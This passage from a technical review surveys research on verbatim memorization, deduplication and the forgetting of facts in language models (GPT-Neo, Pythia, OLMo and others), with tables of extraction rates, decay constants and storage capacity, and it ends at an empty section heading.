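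A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The largest model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, so a model may reproduce a passage after a long prompt even if it doesn't after a short one. These percentages are high because the sample overrepresents copied text. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens in 7% of cases and the smallest model in 4%.

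A good model can complete some passages it has never seen, such as a list of prices that rise in steps of ten dollars. To measure how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, and some of that text probably appeared in both collections. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so it had memorized most of the passages it completed.

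Memorization rose less regularly with the number of copies in T5, a family of models that learn to fill in randomly deleted tokens. T5 models perfectly restored a larger share of the passages that occurred 138 to 158 times than of those that occurred 159 to 196 times, because much of the first group was blank space. They also memorized far less overall, and the model with 3 billion parameters restored only 3.5% of the passages that occurred 100 times.

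Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4 with and without repeated text. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, the model trained on deduplicated text recited 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on everything. Deduplication helped only for passages with up to about 100 copies. Passages with at least 408 copies in the original corpus were significantly easier to extract than those with fewer, even from the models trained on deduplicated text. The researchers suspect that deduplication missed many variants of the most copied passages. For example, a program that removes 99% of 5,000 copies still leaves 50.

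### When the model writes freely

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured unprompted copying in models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They generated large amounts of text, looked for 100-character sequences from the training data, and scaled the counts to what they would be in an output as large as the training data. A model that had memorized its corpus perfectly and drew passages from it at random would produce a sequence with d copies about d times.

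The real models produced almost every sequence far less often than that, especially those with few copies. But the rate rose much faster than the number of copies. A sequence that occurred 10 times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often in the output as a sequence that occurred once. If the rate follows a power law between these two points, doubling the number of copies multiplies the rate by eight. Heavily duplicated text therefore makes up a larger share of the text a model reproduces word for word than of its training data.

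Kandpal and colleagues did not settle the reason, but part of it is that the probability of producing a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small gains per token multiply. The effect also depends on the sampling method, the rule by which software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Plain sampling picks each token with the probability the model gives it. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which favours the likelier tokens. The table shows the chance of getting 25 correct tokens in a row once a passage has begun, assuming the correct token has only one alternative at every step.

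| Probability of each correct token | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.013% | 1.5% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.38% | 22% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 7.2% | 74% | 100% |

If extra copies raise the probability of each token from 0.6 to 0.8, the passage becomes more than a thousand times as likely under plain sampling. The extraction test gives the same result in both cases, because greedy decoding only requires the correct token to be the most likely one at each step. A passage can therefore be fully extractable and still almost never appear unprompted.

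Kandpal and colleagues found that models copied more training text at lower temperatures and with top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most likely tokens. Even with plain sampling, copying rose more than proportionally with the number of duplicates, so these methods strengthen that pattern but do not cause it. The pattern also held across different model sizes and sequence lengths. Training for twice as many epochs roughly tripled the copying of both rare and common sequences.

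Kandpal and colleagues also confirmed that deduplication sharply reduces unprompted copying, using two of the models trained by Lee and colleagues. A million samples from the model trained on all of C4 contained 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from the training data, compared with 68,090 for the model trained without repeated passages.

### Passages that seem to need only one copy

Much of the research on rare passages uses Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and many public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, sampled 5,000 sequences and found that 94% of those that Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They then read through the other 6%, which seemed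 to be rare passages that the model could recite anyway. All of them fell into four types:

| Type | Share | Why the model can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The wording is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differ in spacing, punctuation or a few words |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a pattern, such as a numbered list |
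| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns in a way the prompt makes clear |

The researchers had undercounted the copies of some of these passages. They found that the model could already produce the rest before it was trained on them. They concluded that memorization after one exposure is probably an illusion.

The researchers also tested this directly by continuing training from a single checkpoint, with one model on the original data and another on the same data with new passages inserted. The passages came from web pages published after The Pile. After one exposure, the model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite at most about 12 tokens of a new passage, or about 5 if the passage's tokens had been shuffled into random order. Both results come from batches of 128 examples. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, in which one passage has less influence.

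Later checkpoints memorized more from the same number of exposures, and a larger model reproduced longer passages after 20 exposures than a smaller one did after 40. Passages in normal English were usually easier to memorize than shuffled ones. A model that already predicts ordinary text well has less to learn about a new passage. In one set of memorized passages, a model that had not been trained on them correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens.

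*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia models memorized by how many copies they had and how predictable they were. A passage counts as recitation if it has at least six duplicates, reconstruction if it follows a repeating or counting pattern, and recollection if neither applies. Recitation always made up most of the memorized passages, but recollection's share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion).

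This finding may be consistent with that of Huang and colleagues, because a passage with fewer than six exact duplicates can have many near-duplicates. Recollected passages often came from legal or religious texts, which exist in many slightly different versions. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model learns the small differences between versions. Their result is good evidence that larger models can recite text that has few exact copies, but much weaker evidence that one exposure is enough.

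Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether models can still recite text after every exact copy is removed from the training data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens and found 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it could recite when given the first. They then removed every exact copy of these sequences and trained a new model from scratch. In experiments of this kind, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the removed sequences. The researchers searched the training data for the sources of some of these completions and found near-duplicates every time.

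They then applied a much stricter filter that removed any 50-token stretch sharing even five consecutive tokens with a memorized sequence. The retrained model still completed about 1%, but these were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with the exact-copy filter on another open model, OLMo-2-1B, and notes that many of the texts that model had memorized were software licences.

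Invented text avoids much of this problem. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained a model repeatedly on made-up documents and held back others in the same style. The model learned to recite the training documents but completed almost none of those held back.

### Heavily copied passages that fail the test

The largest GPT-Neo model failed to reproduce some passages word for word even though they occurred thousands of times in The Pile. Many of its outputs were close to the original. One stretch of the Apache software licence occurred 5,526 times, and the model reproduced the wording but put the slashes that mark comments in different places. An advertisement for rubbish containers occurred 5,652 times among many slightly different versions, and the model generated similar questions for the customer in different words.

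The test accepts only one continuation of each prompt, so it counts an output as a failure even if it matches text that followed the same prompt elsewhere in the corpus. When Carlini and colleagues accepted any of these continuations, the share of memorized outputs for passages with 100 copies rose from 15.8% to 32.6% in one comparison. A model can also fail by correcting an error in its source. The smallest GPT-Neo model reproduced the typo "United Kingdo" from a conference notice, while the two largest wrote "Kingdom".

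### Predicting what a larger model will memorize

A developer who wants to keep a sensitive passage out of a large model's output might first train a small model on the same data to see what it memorizes. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023). They compared each smaller model with the 12-billion-parameter model, using 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations.

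| Smaller model | Share of its memorized passages that the 12B model also memorized | Share of the 12B model's memorized passages that it identified |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If a small model memorizes a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. But if the small model doesn't, the developer learns little, because the large model also memorizes many passages that the small one doesn't. Stopping a large training run early to check is not much better. About a sixth of the way through training, a checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized only half of the passages that the finished model memorized.

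A developer therefore can't tell from the number of copies alone whether a model will memorize a particular passage. The number of copies predicts the share of passages that a model will memorize, but whether it memorizes a given one also depends on the wording, the other versions in the corpus and the size of the model.

### Experiments with planted books

The studies of GPT-Neo and Pythia's original training data had to count copies in existing text and could miss near-duplicates. More recent experiments insert passages a known number of times. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 83 billion tokens, 2% of which came from old books. For each copy count, they inserted 500 book passages of 8,192 tokens, then prompted the trained models with the first 50 tokens of each passage. The table shows the longest continuation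 each model reproduced without error and the number of passages for which it did so.

| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2 passages) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

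With fewer than 8 copies, no model recited more than 50 tokens. With 128 copies, the largest model recited nearly half of the passages to the end. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on the training process, also concludes that recitation requires substantial repetition. It cites *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models trained for memorization research, as further support.

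Xu and colleagues also qualified the earlier finding about prompt length. In their smaller models, short prompts worked better than long ones when both came from the very beginning of the training passage. Recall fell sharply when the prompt began even 64 or 128 tokens later. Longer prompts then helped, but never fully made up the difference. A test that prompts from later in a passage can therefore miss that the model has memorized it.

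The training objective also matters. Many models, including DeepSeek-V3 and several models for writing code, learn partly by filling in the middle of a text. Software cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle section to the end, so the model predicts that section from the text on both sides of it. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares this with ordinary left-to-right training, using two models with 3 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that occurred from 1 to 128 times.

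Both models received 100-token prompts taken from random places in the excerpts. The next 32 tokens counted as extractable if the model gave the whole sequence a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.81 per token. Of the roughly 337,000 prompts, 3,279 had extractable continuations with the left-to-right model and 2,230 with the fill-in-the-middle model.

The left-to-right model's extraction rate rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, as in GPT-Neo. The fill-in-the-middle model's rate started lower but rose roughly linearly, and at 128 copies it was slightly higher than the left-to-right model's. von Arx and Dieudonné point out that left-to-right training presents every copy in the same way, while fill-in-the-middle training cuts each copy in a new place. Each copy is therefore a somewhat different training example, which may be why the benefit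 of further copies did not shrink as quickly. For continuations of 50 tokens instead of 32, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more copies to catch up. No text occurred more than 128 times, so the linear trend may not continue beyond that point.

Developers can also change the training to reduce recitation of repeated text. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with the Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the model never trains on the complete sequence. The models' overlap with planted book passages stayed at the level expected for unrelated text, however often the passages had occurred. This protection might not hold for text with many variants. When Liu and colleagues trained existing models on versions of a text with different tokens replaced at random, the models learned to recite the original, which had never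 appeared whole in their training.

Xu and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models have consistently needed fewer copies, so the largest current models may recite passages that occurred fewer than 8 times, but we can't tell from these experiments how few copies would be enough.

### Recited text and a model's views

If a model recites a long, unpredictable passage, that passage or something very close to it was almost certainly in the training data, probably many times. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, adds that a model that has memorized a text describing a fact has also memorized the fact, though only in a "low-level representation". The model can produce the words that state the fact when given the preceding words, but it may fail to answer a question that phrases the fact differently.

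Recitation is even weaker evidence that a model favours a claim. In the dam example, the extraction test can't show which cause the model favours, because the same model could recite the agency story through to the earthquake or one of the ten other articles through to poor maintenance, depending on which opening it gets.

Repeated copies can make a model far better at predicting a passage even when an extraction test fails. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues placed 4,000 tokens of varying, unrelated text before each repeated book passage during training. Even after 128 copies, the outputs of the model with 8 billion parameters overlapped with the real continuations no more than unrelated texts do. But its perplexity on those continuations was 3.6, compared with 82 for passages it had seen once (lower perplexity means better prediction). The two measures can differ because researchers compute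 perplexity with all the earlier tokens correct, while in recitation one wrong token can cause errors in the rest.

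## What does one exposure to a fact do, and how quickly does it fade?

Researchers measure the effect of a single exposure to a fact by tracking the probability a model assigns to the right words before and after training on them.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied this using facts that could not have been in the model's earlier training data. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about invented subjects, such as a fortieth government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon. They then continued pretraining checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion parameters, on its usual data and inserted the passages into some batches. They inserted forty passages once and another forty ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. They also inserted the last forty ten times, but with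 new wording each time. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without any of the passages.

Each passage came with 15 test sentences whose last few words stated a fact. Five were exact sentences from the passage, five were paraphrases of those sentences, and five required combining several sentences.

The first measure is the immediate gain, which Chang and colleagues call effectivity. It is how much the log probability of the final words rises from just before the exposure to its peak in the next 50 steps. The rise takes several steps because each parameter update uses a running average of recent gradients.

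The second measure is retention. Write ℓ for the log probability of the final words:

R(t) = (ℓ at t steps after the last peak − ℓ before the first exposure) / (ℓ at the last peak − ℓ before the first exposure)

R is 1 at the peak and 0 when none of the gain is left. For the passages inserted ten times, R is the remaining share of the combined gain from all ten exposures.

### Each exposure helps at once, then the gain leaks away

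The probability of the right words jumped after every exposure and began to fall soon afterwards. The gain was largest for exact test sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations. The first exposure to a passage gave the largest gain, and later ones all gave roughly the same amount. Identical copies raised the log probability more than reworded versions did, even on the paraphrased test sentences, but the gain from copies faded faster. By step 2,000, copies and reworded versions had reached a similar level.

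The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from an exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. More pretraining did not appear to help a model learn a new fact faster. Checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about the same amount, even when the researchers gave all three the same step size.

### The decay law

Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, retention fell in a roughly straight line. Between steps t₁ and t₂ after the last peak, it changes by

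ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

where a is the decay constant. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the equation describes a logarithmic decline. Each tenfold increase in the time elapsed costs the same number of percentage points, whereas under a power law it would cost the same proportion of whatever was left.

These are the constants for the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint:

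| Test sentence | Ten identical copies | Ten reworded versions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combination | 0.20 | 0.15 |

To use the law, we need the base of its logarithm. The equation doesn't give it, but the paper's appendix suggests base 10. The appendix lists the point where each fitted line reaches zero, in "log(Tokens)". For exact sentences after identical copies, that point is 11.02, which in base 10 is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps of 4.2 million tokens each. With natural logarithms it would be about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch. Base 10 also fits the slope, since a line that falls by 0.25 per factor of ten and reaches zero at 25,000 steps equals 1 at about 2.5 steps. With natural logarithms, a line with the same slope and zero point would put retention above 100% for the first 450 steps.

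After t steps, retention from identical copies is therefore about 0.25 · log₁₀(25,000 / t). At 100 steps, this is 0.25 × 2.40, or 60%. For reworded versions, the constant in the same formula is 0.21, and retention reaches zero at about 56,000 steps.

| Steps since the last peak | Left after identical copies | Left after reworded versions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 37% |
| 10,000 (extrapolated) | 10% | 16% |

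Most of the loss comes early. The first 100 steps cost 40 points, and the next 900 cost another 25.

Chang and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps models because gains from varied wording last longer. Their data support this only weakly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the decay constant was lower with reworded versions, meaning slower forgetting, in seven of nine comparisons. It was lower in only one of nine in their test of smaller batches, and never lower for the smaller model at the middle checkpoint.

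### The learnability threshold

If the gain from an exposure eventually disappears, a model that sees a fact too rarely loses each gain before the next exposure, no matter how long training lasts. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures at which gains can still build up. They estimate it from the point where retention reaches zero, which is 105 billion tokens in the example above. A maximum interval between exposures implies a minimum share of the corpus, so fading may be one reason, besides competition for parameters, why a threshold frequency exists.

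The table shows what the law would imply for a fact that returns at regular intervals, if every exposure adds the same gain, each gain fades along the line for identical copies, and the gains add up. It gives the total gain left just before the next exposure, once training has run long enough for that total to settle.

| Steps between exposures | Total, in multiples of one fresh gain |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27 |
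| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 25,000 or more | 0 |

On these assumptions, the total stops growing after 25,000 steps, because the oldest gains disappear as fast as new ones arrive. Chang and colleagues expect the gains on any fact that returns within the threshold to build up until the model can state it. That seems too optimistic if gains vanish completely, because a fact that returns every 10,000 steps is well within the threshold, but its total never gets far above a single gain.

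Chang and colleagues inferred the threshold and call it theoretical. They note that it may differ from the point where their fitted lines reach zero, because they inserted the facts artificially, and that it probably varies with the kind of fact, the number of related facts in the corpus and whether texts from different dates contradict each other. They also extrapolated far beyond their data, tracking the fading gains for 1,500 steps and extending the line to 25,000. Small differences in slope shift the zero point greatly, and their estimates for the larger model range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. They did not test whether the model could state the facts in its own output.

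Batch size strongly affected the estimated threshold. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger immediate gain, but the decay constant rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and the threshold fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. The threshold fell much less in training steps, from about 25,000 to 11,000. Most of the drop in tokens occurred because a model trained with the smaller batch makes 16 times as many updates on the same amount of text. The smaller model also had a shorter threshold than the larger one, at about 40 billion tokens for exact sentences after identical copies.

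### Measuring the fade against a twin model

Researchers can isolate the effect of one exposure by training two models on data that differs by a single text. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens and inserted one 194-token passage at step 200 of 9,536. They repeated this with eight random starting points and two passages. Fifty steps after the insertion, loss on a passage was about 0.04 per token lower in models that had seen it than in models that had seen the other passage. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

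This is weaker evidence of complete forgetting than the title suggests. For one passage, the final test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.079, almost twice the original gain of 0.044, so it would probably have missed the gain even if the model had kept all of it. For the other passage, the smallest reliably detectable effect was 0.025 and the original gain was 0.039. That result makes it unlikely that the model kept most of the gain, but it could have kept a third.

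In a much larger experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a stage of 50 billion tokens that follows the main pretraining. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty, randomly chose one of each pair to insert, and used the developers' own run for comparison. At the end of the stage, one exposure had raised the average log probability of a new document by 0.022 per token, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The inserted document had gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

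The average gain was 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The shares of the true peak are lower, because the first measurement came on average 495 steps after the exposure, when some of the gain had already faded. Chang and colleagues' line for identical copies, also measured from step 495, gives 72%, 41% and 15% at the midpoints of those ranges. The two experiments differ in model size, batch size and step size, so part of this agreement may be luck. Still, it suggests a logarithmic decline is a fair description well beyond 1,500 steps.

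Documents from the first 4,000 steps had a peak gain of 0.084 and kept 21% of it, while documents from after step 20,000 had a peak gain of 0.022 and kept 82%. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018, so testing only the finished model would have hidden all this forgetting. The step size fell steadily to zero during this stage, so late documents had a smaller initial effect but were followed by less training that could weaken it. These two differences might not cancel under a different schedule. After later training to turn the model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average gain remained.

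Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured forgetting without inserting any text into the training data. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, showing it each text once and keeping the step size constant. They then compared each checkpoint's loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on unseen text. The advantage of seen text was greatest about 150 million tokens after the model saw it and mostly disappeared between 1 and 5 billion tokens, a range they call the retention window.

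The curves for checkpoints between 20 billion and 500 billion tokens overlapped, so the model did not retain text for longer after further training. Chang and colleagues likewise found that the decay did not slow when they held the step size constant. The window is far shorter than Chang and colleagues' estimates of 40 and 105 billion tokens, but it applies to ordinary text that a much smaller model saw once. Zuo and colleagues expect larger models to have longer windows, though they tested only one size.

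Models learn and forget real facts in the same way during ordinary pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on factual questions every 20,000 training steps. The model kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout training. It learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest, possibly because smaller updates do less damage to what the model already knows.

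### What comes after a fact affects whether it survives

The decay law depends only on elapsed time, but forgetting also depends on what the model trains on in the meantime. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3, an open model, on invented facts one after another, such as the existence of a metal that melts when it is cooled. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialized dataset.) For each fact, they trained the model either on the same statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After 20 facts, the 4-billion-parameter version correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones when all the training used repeated statements, and 46% when it all used varied examples.

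That comparison doesn't show whether the varied examples made the facts they taught harder to forget or did less harm to the model's memory of other facts. The researchers therefore taught the model one fact and then ten more, and changed the examples for each stage separately. The table gives the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
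|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained a fact depended mainly on the form of the later training, which made a difference of about 38 points. The form of the original training made no clear difference.

O'Neill and colleagues note that repeating a single sentence for 24 steps changes the parameters more than training on 24 different examples, and that larger changes cause more forgetting. The harm may therefore come from the size of the updates rather than the lack of variety. The percentages also don't apply to pretraining, where each batch mixes millions of tokens of unrelated text. Even training on varied examples damaged the model, lowering its average score on unrelated tasks from 81% to 62% after 20 facts.

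### Facts that are hidden rather than erased

A model that fails every question about a fact can still retain traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact. In the median case, 69% of the original gain in the log probability of the fact's statement remained. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The newer facts seem to have replaced the older ones in the model's answers without erasing them from its parameters, though the researchers did not show that the older facts could be recovered.

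In another experiment, lost facts did partly return, even though they never reappeared in training. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two groups of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose biographies overlapped with only the second group. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined for good.

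The researchers explain this with a small network that links subjects to answers. The network represents each subject as a vector with a part common to all subjects and a part unique to that subject. If α is the strength of the common part, training on new facts moves the internal state of every old fact by about

−α · (average gradient on the new facts)

The unique parts mostly cancel out, so all the old facts shift together. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, this shift favours those answers everywhere and hides old answers that come from other parts, but the differences between the old facts remain.

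The recovery comes from normalization, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that length and leaves less for the unique parts. Telling the new facts apart eventually requires those unique parts, so training shrinks the shift again and recall of the old facts returns. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up and cause the slow final decline. When new answers came from the whole vocabulary, recall declined slowly without collapsing. Subtracting the common shift also removed the collapse in a transformer (the standard type of language model) trained on synthetic data.

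Older models showed signs of such recoveries. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught 23 types of fact, such as birthplaces and native languages, to BERT and GPT-2 one type at a time, and then repeated the cycle. Pretrained models sometimes forgot one type suddenly and regained it after training on an unrelated type. Over several cycles, they came to retain all the types. Models without pretraining forgot each type almost as soon as training on the next one began, and repeating the cycle hardly helped.

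Cao and colleagues also found that longer pretraining improved retention, which seems to conflict with the results for OLMo. But OLMo's earliest tested checkpoint had already been trained on about 170 billion tokens, so the improvement may happen before that point.

### Does the spacing of exposures matter?

Ordinary pretraining shuffles the corpus, so the interval between exposures to a fact is random. Several groups have tried to control it. Zuo and colleagues repeated 800 million tokens of mathematics text and varied how much web text they mixed in, which changed how much the model read before it saw the same page again. When a page returned every 0.85 billion tokens, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes. The peak came after about 125 passes at 0.95 billion tokens and about 175 at 1.6 billion. Doubling the interval to 3.2 billion made little further difference, as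 one would expect if the model had already forgotten most of the page by then.

However, variety may explain part of the benefit that Zuo and colleagues attribute to spacing. Adding just 6% web text to the pure mathematics text greatly improved the scores, even though it hardly changed the spacing.

Since forgetting is fast at first and then slows, it might be best to review a text soon after the first exposure and then at longer and longer intervals. *FOREVER* (2026) reports that when models learned a series of tasks with the same total amount of review, widening intervals consistently gave better results than equal or shrinking ones.

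Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, scheduled reviews of each text separately with SuperMemo-2, a method designed for studying with flashcards. A text first returns after 1 step, then after 6, and each later interval is about 2.5 times the one before. If the model predicts the text poorly, the interval goes back to 1 step. They continued pretraining two models on recent changes to Wikipedia and tested them on questions about the older version. In the three review methods, old text made up about 20% of the training data.

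| Training | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| Old text chosen at random | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Hardest old text first | 27.4% | not tested |
| Spaced review | 49.0% | 51.6% |

Spaced review did best in both models, but the large effect in TinyLlama is hard to interpret. The questions were MMLU-style multiple choice, where guessing scores 25%, so a model that scores 11.7% has probably forgotten facts and also stopped answering in the expected form. The result also depended heavily on the amount of review. When the researchers raised the share of old text from 20% to 35%, TinyLlama's score with spaced review fell from 49.6% to 23.4%, which the theory of spacing does not predict. The result for Llama is more believable but much smaller, with spaced review 5.4 points ahead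 of random review.

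## How many exposures does a fact need before a model can recall it?

The number of exposures a fact needs depends heavily on how recall is tested, so there is no single answer. Suppose a model has trained on several texts that give the year a bridge opened. Researchers can measure how much probability it assigns to the right year after a familiar sentence, offer it four years to choose from, or ask when the bridge opened and accept only the exact year. A model that has learned only the approximate period will often pick the right year out of four but seldom produce it unaided.

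Researchers also count exposures in different ways. When they plant invented facts in the training data, they know how many texts state each one. In a real corpus, they usually count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. In the dam example, that count would include an article that mentions the earthquake only to say that engineers had ruled it out. Larger models also generally recall more facts from the same text.

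### How many biographies fit in a model?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store when it sees every fact 1,000 or 100 times in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Software wrote a new biography for each exposure by choosing and ordering sentence templates at random, so a model saw the same facts many times but almost never the same text. The models had a slightly modernized GPT-2 design, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and trained only on these biographies.

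Allen-Zhu and Li express the result in bits per parameter. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among M equally likely options contains log₂ M bits.

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
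| Total | about 212 trillion combinations | 47.59 |

For N people and a model with P parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

R = [N · log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N · log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. p₁ is the model's average loss on a person's name, and p₂ is its average loss on all of that person's attributes together. A model that guesses the attributes at random has a p₂ of log S₀, which makes the second term zero. A model that recalls every attribute perfectly has a p₂ of zero and scores the full 47.6 bits per person. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so each name adds at most log₂(N₀/N) bits.

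After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored at least 1 bit per parameter.

A model with 100 million parameters can therefore store about 200 million bits after 1,000 exposures. That is enough for about 3.8 million biographies at 53 bits each, including 5.4 bits for the name. After 100 exposures, the same model can store about as much information as 1.9 million biographies contain. Recall was nearly perfect only when the facts needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so 3.4 million is a safer estimate of how many complete biographies the model can recall after 1,000 exposures.

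After 100 exposures, a model with enough spare room still learned nearly everything, so the drop from 2 bits to 1 doesn't mean that a model stores only half of each fact. How many exposures a fact needs depends partly on how much else the model has to store. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Lack of space is therefore probably not the main reason when a much larger model fails to recall an obscure fact from an encyclopedia.

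### Accuracy against exposures for invented facts

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) mixed invented facts into ordinary web text, which is closer to real pretraining. One of the 2,048 facts was that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents, including advertisements, news items and forum replies, that stated or implied it. Gaber and colleagues then trained models with 360 million parameters on about 7.2 billion tokens and tested each fact with five new four-choice questions.

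Accuracy rose from 34% for facts the model had never seen to 96% for facts it had seen 1,000 times. It climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Gaber and colleagues describe the rise as roughly logarithmic. The table shows a curve of the form a · log(n + 1) + b drawn through the 34% and 96% measurements, so its other accuracy values are estimates. The last column assumes that the model knows some facts and guesses 34% of the rest correctly.

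| Exposures | Accuracy on the curve | Share of facts known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0% |
| 20 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 75% | 63% |
| 300 | 85% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 94% |

On this curve, the first 20 exposures add 27 points and the last 700 add 11. A model does not suddenly know a fact at any particular number of exposures. Some facts need few exposures and others need hundreds, so any single reported number depends on the success rate the researcher chose as well as the test.

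The second set of facts is about invented people with common names. Models scored 60% on these without having seen any of the facts, and levelled off at about 87%. A score of 60% on this set therefore shows no learning, though it would show substantial learning on the first set. Gaber and colleagues suspect that text about real people with the same names, or weaknesses in the questions, made some answers easy to guess.

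About 1,000 exposures were enough for a model to recall nearly all facts in both studies, but this figure may not apply to facts below the threshold frequency that Gu and colleagues found.

### Counting relevant documents in real corpora

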